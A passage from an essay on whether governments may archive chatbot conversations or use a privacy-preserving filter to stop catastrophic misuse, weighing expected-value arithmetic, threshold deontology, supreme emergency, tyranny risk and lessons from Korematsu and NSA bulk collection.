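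Barak's version is wider because he compares a law with hypothetical laws that the legislature could have passed instead. But a legislature can pass a different law by voting, whereas engineers would have to build an attested filter, which might take years. A court can't strike down a measure merely because somebody might have invented a better one.

Still, one can judge the earlier decision separately. A police officer who expects violent confrontations every week and always leaves his stun gun at the station may have to shoot when someone attacks him. Even if the shooting is necessary, he is to blame for leaving the stun gun behind. In the same way, a government that can foresee that it will want to monitor chatbots has a reason to develop a method that protects privacy beforehand.

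The marginal reading lets us estimate roughly how much effort that reason justifies. Suppose a private filter would cost $50 million to develop, has a 60% chance of working, and would keep 100 million users' conversations out of an archive if it worked. The expected cost is about 83 cents for each user spared. If sparing one user is worth more than that, the government should pay for the work. The cost per user spared would be much higher if the filter had a 1% chance of working, or if nobody was likely to propose an archive anyway.

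The law offers limited support. Under the statute behind *Holt*, a government may have to incur expenses in its own operations to avoid burdening religion, so cost alone doesn't excuse it from using a milder measure. But paying for an existing alternative is a smaller demand than paying to invent one.

Test bans offer a precedent. In 1959 the Pentagon's research agency began Project Vela, which paid for seismology and a worldwide network of seismographs. Better instruments revealed more from outside a country's borders, so there was less need to send inspectors in. AI agreements may need a similar head start. Harack and colleagues estimated that verifying what data centres compute would take five years of serious effort, so states that might want such an agreement in 2031 would have to begin now.

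A government can use the intrusive measure for a limited time while it builds the milder one, so a duty to develop alternatives need not give everyone an excuse to wait for a better tool. A more serious risk is that officials might be tempted to use a filter built for an emergency on people whom nobody would otherwise have monitored. Researchers can reduce that risk by developing the filter on staged conversations and not connecting it to a real service until a legislature has approved its use.

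## Does the obligation survive when human survival is at stake?

Many people would keep a private filter and accept the loss if each of the ten extra attempts it misses every year could kill 50 people. But if one of those attempts might kill everyone, worrying about who reads a chat log can seem irresponsible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a sufficiently dangerous technology could make it necessary to watch the whole population.

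### What no danger can justify

Even on the marginal reading, a more intrusive measure must provide extra safety. The danger of extinction makes any extra safety enormously valuable. But if the filter stops the same attempts as the archive, the archive provides no extra safety, so the danger, however grave, is no reason to prefer it.

Gloria Z imagines someone who wants to ban private AI products and sees lost privacy as a "freedom tax", a sacrifice people must make for safety. That sacrifice makes sense only if it makes people at least somewhat safer. Gloria Z considers eroding privacy one of the worst ways AI governance could go wrong, and suspects that we don't have to choose between verification and privacy.

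A government that warns of extinction therefore still has to show that its measure stops more attempts. Suppose the archive drives 11 of the 200 attackers to run an equally capable model at home, and the filter drives away none. The archive then stops 95% of the remaining 189, or about 179.6, while the filter stops 180. Anyone worried about extinction would have to choose the filter, even if they didn't care about privacy.

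### Eighty thousand expected deaths

The harder case is the one in which full monitoring really does stop ten more attempts a year. Suppose each missed attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. Then the ten extra misses cost

10 × 1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 expected deaths a year.

"Expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes. Each year, there would be a one-in-100,000 chance that everyone would die, and otherwise nobody would.

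Comparing this with privacy requires a common unit. In a 2008 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan used what he called a standard value of $10 million per life. At that value, 80,000 deaths come to $800 billion a year, or $8,000 for each of the service's 100 million users. Full monitoring would be worth it unless the loss of privacy cost the average user more than $8,000 a year.

| Chance that a missed attempt kills everyone | Expected deaths a year | Loss of privacy per user that would cancel the benefit |
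|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 80,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 800 | $80 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 8 | $0.80 |

Someone who reasons by expected value accepts whatever this table implies, and that is a respectable position. Engineers decide how high to build a flood wall by multiplying the chance of a flood by the damage it would do, and it's hard to see why a life lost in a rare disaster should count for less than one lost in a common accident.

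This method sets no fixed limit on how intrusive a measure can be, though. Full monitoring still misses ten attempts a year. If cameras in every user's home would stop one of those attempts, they would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth $800 per user. If each attempt were ten times as dangerous, the cameras would be worth $8,000 per user, and many people who accepted the archive would have to accept the cameras too.

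By the same arithmetic, stopping a single attempt is worth $80 billion. A government that believed this figure would be spending heavily on DNA screening, vaccines and better private filters, none of which require anyone to read a stranger's conversations. If it has spent almost nothing on these and wants only the archive, there is reason to doubt that it believes its own figure.

### Rights that give way at a threshold

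Many philosophers reject this kind of calculation because they think some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best result, a view called deontology. Deontology is hard to defend when respecting one person's rights would let thousands of others die.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore addresses that problem by adding a threshold. On his view, as described in *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000), nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but if enough people are at risk, torture becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory. A right not to be monitored without suspicion could work the same way. It would still hold if a filter caught slightly fewer fraudsters than an archive, but would give way to a real danger of extinction. The main strength of this view is that it matches what most people seem to think.

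Alexander objects that nobody can say where the threshold is, or why torture should become permissible at 1,000 lives and not at 900 or 2,000. Hurd, in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), summarises him as charging that thresholds are "alien additions made by a theory desperate to avoid otherwise devastating counterexamples." A defender can answer that many reasonable lines are a little arbitrary. A country has to choose some voting age, and 18 is reasonable even though 17 or 19 would also have worked.

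That reply is less help with another of Alexander's objections, which he and Moore give in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Deontological Ethics*. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it may be permissible to pull one more person into danger, because that makes it permissible to kill an innocent person and save everybody else. A similar problem could realistically arise with monitoring. A government whose danger estimate falls just short of the threshold could cut its budget for DNA screening, which would raise the estimate and permit the government to read everyone's conversations. Any sensible threshold would need a rule against counting danger that the government created or neglected.

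The chatbot case also differs from the usual examples because nobody is certain to die. If the threshold is a million lives and only the size of the possible disaster counts, even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction crosses it. If expected deaths count instead, 80,000 falls short of the threshold. According to the encyclopedia entry, deontologists have only recently begun to work out how their rules apply when outcomes are uncertain, so threshold deontology has no settled answer here.

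Some versions set a higher threshold for more serious wrongs. It takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby, and presumably less to justify reading a chat than torturing someone. But a sliding threshold may be equivalent to ordinary expected-value reasoning with a heavier weight on the wrong, and a large enough danger outweighs any fixed weight. For example, if a government gave lost privacy 100 times its normal weight, full monitoring would still be justified as long as each user lost less than $80 worth of privacy a year, instead of $8,000 at the normal weight.

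It is also unclear how to reason once the danger has crossed the threshold. Most plausibly, rights still count in choosing among measures that would avert the disaster. For example, a danger that justifies keeping readable logs for 30 days doesn't automatically justify keeping them for ten years.

### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer thinks a country may break the rule against attacking civilians only if the danger is both imminent and exceptionally terrible, such as the destruction of its whole community. A large number of threatened deaths is not enough by itself. He calls such a danger a "supreme emergency", an idea he developed in discussing Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it seemed close to losing the war to the Nazis. Even in a supreme emergency, he thinks the people who break the rule have done wrong and remain guilty. Primoratz's *Civilian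 Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* contrasts this exception with the stricter view that nothing can override civilians' immunity.

Extinction is terrible enough to count as a supreme emergency, but a one-in-100,000 chance each year, for as long as people use chatbots, is not imminent in any ordinary sense. It is more like the danger from asteroids than the danger from an army at the border. If a chronic risk like that counted, the emergency would never end, and the exception would always override the rule.

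Walzer argues that Britain's emergency ended long before the bombing did. Britain no longer faced probable defeat once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, but the heaviest raids came later.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer also suggests that people feel uneasy about preventive war because a country can rightly fight only after someone has threatened it. This bears on monitoring because nearly all the people whose conversations would go into the archive have threatened nobody.

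A serious weakness of the imminence requirement is that it may be met too late. Someone about to release an engineered virus is unlikely to announce it, and officials can look up his earlier questions only if an archive already exists. A defender of monitoring could say that the right moment to act is the last moment when acting would help. That is sometimes true, but officials could use the same argument to justify almost any measure.

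One middle position is to require specific evidence of a threat. If intelligence agencies learned that a group was currently using chatbots to design a pathogen, the danger would be imminent, and several weeks of full monitoring might be defensible. A general worry that somebody may try it one day would not be enough.

One could also object that Walzer's conditions are too strict here, since he designed them for killing civilians. Reading people's conversations is a much smaller wrong, and a smaller emergency might excuse it. That seems right, but it relies on the sliding threshold again, with all its problems.

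In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether the doctrine applies neutrally, so that a country's enemies could invoke it too. When the danger is to all of humanity, it seems they could, because every government could claim the same emergency, including governments that would use an archive to find dissidents. Anyone who defends the exception for their own country should be willing to let those governments use it as well.

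### Limits that hold whatever the total

Some philosophers think certain rights hold no matter how many people die. Kant wrote "Better the whole people should perish" than that injustice be done, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the line as hyperbole. Taken literally, Kant's line would require letting humanity go extinct rather than violating the privacy of people's chats, and very few people could accept that.

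A milder version of the objection applies only to adding up harms across people. John Taurek argued that harm to two people isn't twice as bad as harm to one, because each of them suffers only his own harm. On this view, the harm to weigh in the chatbot example is each user's extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying each year, not the total of 80,000 deaths. At $10 million per life, eliminating that risk is worth $100 a year to each user.

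The earlier figure was $8,000 because there are 80 people in the world for every user, and each user's lost privacy was weighed against the safety of all 80. Many people who would give up their privacy for $8,000 would not for $100. The disagreement about whether to add up safety benefits across people therefore changes the result as much as an 80-fold change in the probability would.

Taurek's view is hard to accept, though. If harms never add up, there is no reason to save five people from a runaway trolley instead of one. Most deontologists don't go that far. Robert Nozick, who also stressed that persons are separate, still acknowledged that moral catastrophes exist.

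Another family of views forbids using people as a mere means, but these views may not protect the users at all. A surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs to save five others needs that patient, whereas an archive would catch the same attackers even if the other 99,999,800 people had never signed up. The archive therefore arguably doesn't use those people, however much it exposes them. If engineers trained new filters on the innocent users' conversations, they would be using those users. But the encyclopedia describes one version of this view that protects only a person's body, labour and talents, and it's doubtful whether a chat about one's debts is any of these.

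Hardly anyone thinks privacy is absolute, since judges issue search warrants every day. A narrower absolute limit is easier to defend, such as the German Constitutional Court's statement that the state may never record the whole of its citizens' exercise of their freedoms. That limit applies no matter how many crimes the records would solve, but it forbids only an extreme form of surveillance. It would be harder to defend if total recording were ever the only way to keep the citizens alive, because obeying it would leave nobody to enjoy the freedom it protects.

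### Surveillance as a catastrophic risk

So far, the calculation has included only the lives full monitoring would save and the privacy it would take away. Full monitoring could also help cause a disaster. Suppose it adds a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny, and suppose that would be as bad as extinction. This added risk is exactly as large as the extinction risk from the ten extra missed attempts, so monitoring has no advantage even if the loss of privacy is ignored.

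Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is the usual source for this reply. He estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

A 5% chance spread evenly over a thousand years is about one in 20,000 a year. An extra one in 100,000 a year would increase that by a fifth. That looks like a lot to attribute to one company's chat archive, but less so if the archive were part of a system covering every AI provider in the world.

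Caplan doesn't think surveillance is the main danger. He argues that better surveillance would make dissent easier to root out, but would probably not make totalitarian regimes last longer, because they were already very stable while their leaders believed in them. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. Totalitarian rule ended through succession, because Stalin and Mao both died in power and their successors were unwilling to keep making the sacrifices the old policies required.

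He therefore worries more about anything that solves the succession problem, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics within the ruling party, and about world government, which would leave no freer country for the party elite to envy. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

A readable archive of chatbot conversations may be more like the brain scan than the cameras in Orwell's *1984*. An ambitious official who would never criticise the leader in front of a colleague might ask a chatbot whether other countries are better governed. If the security service could read that conversation, it would learn of the private doubts that Caplan thought only a new technology could reveal.

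More recent writers see additional ways for AI to help such regimes:

- *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, and that governments outside the traditional autocracies are expanding it too.
- *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can't be sure of its human supporters' loyalty forever, but could much more easily get permanent loyalty from AI systems.
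- 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that war, resistance and failed succession brought down most totalitarian states. Monitoring would make resistance harder, and loyal AI systems could make succession easier.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), however, predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, because they won't be able to control autonomous systems and will have more unemployed and disaffected citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that surveillance could help a government find coup plotters as well as bioterrorists. A free country with good monitoring might then be less likely to become a tyranny, so the correction for tyranny may not count against monitoring at all.

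Neither side of the comparison can bear much weight, as small changes show:

| Chance that a missed attempt kills everyone | Extra yearly risk of extinction with the filter | Extra yearly risk of tyranny with full monitoring | Smaller total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Full monitoring |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | Private filter |

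No experiment can show which of these rows is right. If 1,000 people had made serious attempts and none had caused extinction, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that the chance per attempt was below about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times higher than one in a million. The tyranny figure is no better supported, because nobody has observed a permanent worldwide tyranny, or the lack of one over a long enough period. Caplan concedes that his estimates involve guesswork.

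Designers of an archive can lower the risk of tyranny by keeping records with separate companies, requiring a judge's order and deleting text quickly. A filter carries some of the same risk if a government can secretly change its targets. The fair comparison is therefore between the specific filter and the specific archive, each with its safeguards.

Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without drastic action. But he thinks people have often exaggerated how intolerable a problem was, and he fears that overblown predictions of doom could become the excuse for a world government. He also warns that totalitarian states are bad at noticing disasters because subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A tyranny set up to prevent extinction might therefore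 be slower to notice the next threat. Caplan wrote on Econlib that none of this keeps him awake at night, and that readers who feared for their own future were taking his chapter too seriously.

### Acting on tiny probabilities

Another way to avoid the conclusion about the 80,000 deaths is to say that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to act on. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that this position is harder to defend than it sounds. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large amount of value can be better than a guaranteed modest amount. In a summary of the paper, Harris gives the example of a donor with £1,500. One charity would use it for mosquito nets and probably save a life. Another hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. The second charity will almost certainly fail, but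 the expected value of donating to it could still be higher.

Most people would buy the nets. The difficulty is to find a principle that supports them without causing trouble elsewhere. A chain of small choices shows the problem:

1. You can certainly save 1,000 lives.
2. You can swap that for a 99% chance of saving 10,000, which looks better.
3. You can swap again for 99% of that chance and ten times as many lives, and so on.

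Each swap looked like an improvement, but after 1,146 of them you have given up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for about a one in 100,000 chance of saving anyone.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory must accept one of three unpleasant results. A reckless theory gives up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. A timid theory allows you to pass up an unlimited gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Timidity has some everyday appeal, but Francis, summarising the paper, illustrates how it can go too far with the example of a person who runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit him on the way to the shops.

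Wilkinson lists further costs of avoiding fanaticism, including that rankings of options may depend on events the choice can't affect. For example, someone might say that each additional good life matters less as the world's total grows. How much it matters to save people today then depends on how many good lives there have already been, so a regulator deciding about chatbots would need to know how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends a version of this argument against two recent critics.

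Opponents of monitoring get less support from this debate than they might hope, because a risk of one in 100,000 a year isn't very small. Roughly one American in 9,000 dies on the road each year, and people don't consider seat belts fanatical. Over a century, a yearly risk of one in 100,000 adds up to about one in 1,000. Someone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities also has to say whether to measure them per attempt, per year or per century.

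The debate does matter in versions of the argument that count future people. Suppose extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. Even if each missed attempt had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it, the ten attempts would mean an expected loss of 100,000 future lives a year. That result depends entirely on multiplying a guess about the far future by a probability that nobody could distinguish from zero. A permanent tyranny could also oppress 10¹⁶ future people, so an opponent can produce an equally large number from an equally small chance of tyranny. It seems wiser to give both calculations little weight than to let whichever one was proposed first decide the matter.

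### What past emergencies suggest

Since the probabilities are so uncertain, it matters who estimates them. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency. They think security and liberty trade off against each other like any two goods, and that the executive has more information and can act faster than a court. They add that judges make mistakes too, and that their lack of expertise does more harm in an emergency. Posner and Vermeule also doubt common claims that officials panic and that emergency powers never go away.

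They accept that their trade-off argument applies only after the government has used every measure that makes people safer without reducing liberty. If a private filter works as well as an archive, there is no trade-off. Deference is also easier to justify for a war that lasts four years than for a danger that will last as long as the technology does.

*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* describes Waldron's 2003 article as a warning against the rhetoric of a "new balance" between security and liberty, which was common after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Waldron argues that people who believe in rights shouldn't assume that a right shrinks whenever the danger grows, since they gave it special protection to prevent that. He also asks whose liberty is reduced for whose security, which the image of a scale hides, and whether the loss of liberty really makes people safer or only makes them feel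 that someone is doing something. Macdonald (2009), in *The unbalanced imagery of anti-terrorism policy*, likewise criticizes both the idea of a trade-off and the image of the scales.

*How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* replies with an old argument from social contract theory that people set up governments to be safe and nobody can enjoy liberty without personal safety, so the two can't be weighed against each other. The argument seems even stronger when extinction is at stake, because people must be alive to have privacy. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, seriously considers whether security is a precondition for enjoying any right. But even if people need *some* security to use their rights, it doesn't follow that every increase in security takes priority over those rights. People have used their rights for centuries while facing yearly risks far greater than one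 in 100,000. They also need security against their own government, and an archive could reduce that security.

*Korematsu v. United States* is the standard warning about deference. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The obvious milder measure was to hold individual hearings and detain only those who seemed dangerous. The government told the Supreme Court that there had been no time, and the Court accepted this in 1944. Justice Murphy dissented. He pointed out that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents in six months and interned only 2,000. (Britain did intern many more after the fall of France, and then released most of them.)

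In the early 1980s researchers found documents that undermined the government's case. The general in charge had originally written that more time wouldn't have helped, because he believed nobody could tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones. War Department officials changed the passage and destroyed copies of the first version. The Supreme Court never learned that other agencies had contradicted his claims about signals to enemy ships. A federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and a commission set up by Congress found that military necessity had not justified the removal. In 2018 Chief Justice Roberts called the Supreme Court's decision against Korematsu "gravely wrong the day it was decided."

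The case shows that a court can apply its strictest test and still get the wrong answer if the government controls the evidence about the alternative, though it doesn't prove that every claim of necessity is false. *Who Holds the Balance* (Sagar, 2009) explains why later review may not fix this. The executive's control over state secrets can also block an inquiry after the event, and partisanship can spoil one even when the facts come out. In Korematsu's case, review took about forty years. An agency that said its classified tests proved private filters inadequate would put a court in much the same position, unless independent experts with security clearance could repeat the tests.

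### Expiry dates and renewed proof

An expiry date limits the damage from a mistaken claim of necessity, but it does little good if renewal is a formality. For example, American presidents have renewed the national emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to renew over time. A simple majority of the legislature could approve them at first, but only for about two months. Continuing them would take 60% of the votes, then 70%, then 80% for every later extension. Legislators facing a real and lasting danger could still reach those thresholds, at least in theory, while a small minority could end powers that were no longer needed. David Cole objected that the scheme concentrates on procedure and would allow the government to detain people without suspicion in the meantime. A wrongful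 measure is still wrong if it is temporary. When extinction is at stake, the scheme would also let just over a fifth of the legislature end a measure that everyone's life depended on.

Evidence may matter more than the size of the vote. After 2001 the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans under a law with an expiry date. Congress renewed that law several times while the public didn't know about the programme and legislators couldn't see what it had achieved. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. With this evidence available when the law next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, from which the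 agency could request particular ones.

This suggests that each renewal of a chatbot archive should require new proof rather than a restatement of the danger. Independent testers would repeat the staged comparison described earlier, using the best private filter available at the time, and publish the result without revealing their methods. The government would also have to report what the archive had caught and what people had used it for. If officials said extinction was possible, they would have to explain which attempts could lead to it and how monitoring would interrupt them, so that other experts could challenge each step.

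A measure that passed would continue for another fixed period. If it failed, the companies would have to stop collecting conversations and delete those already stored, because a later government could still search them for its opponents.
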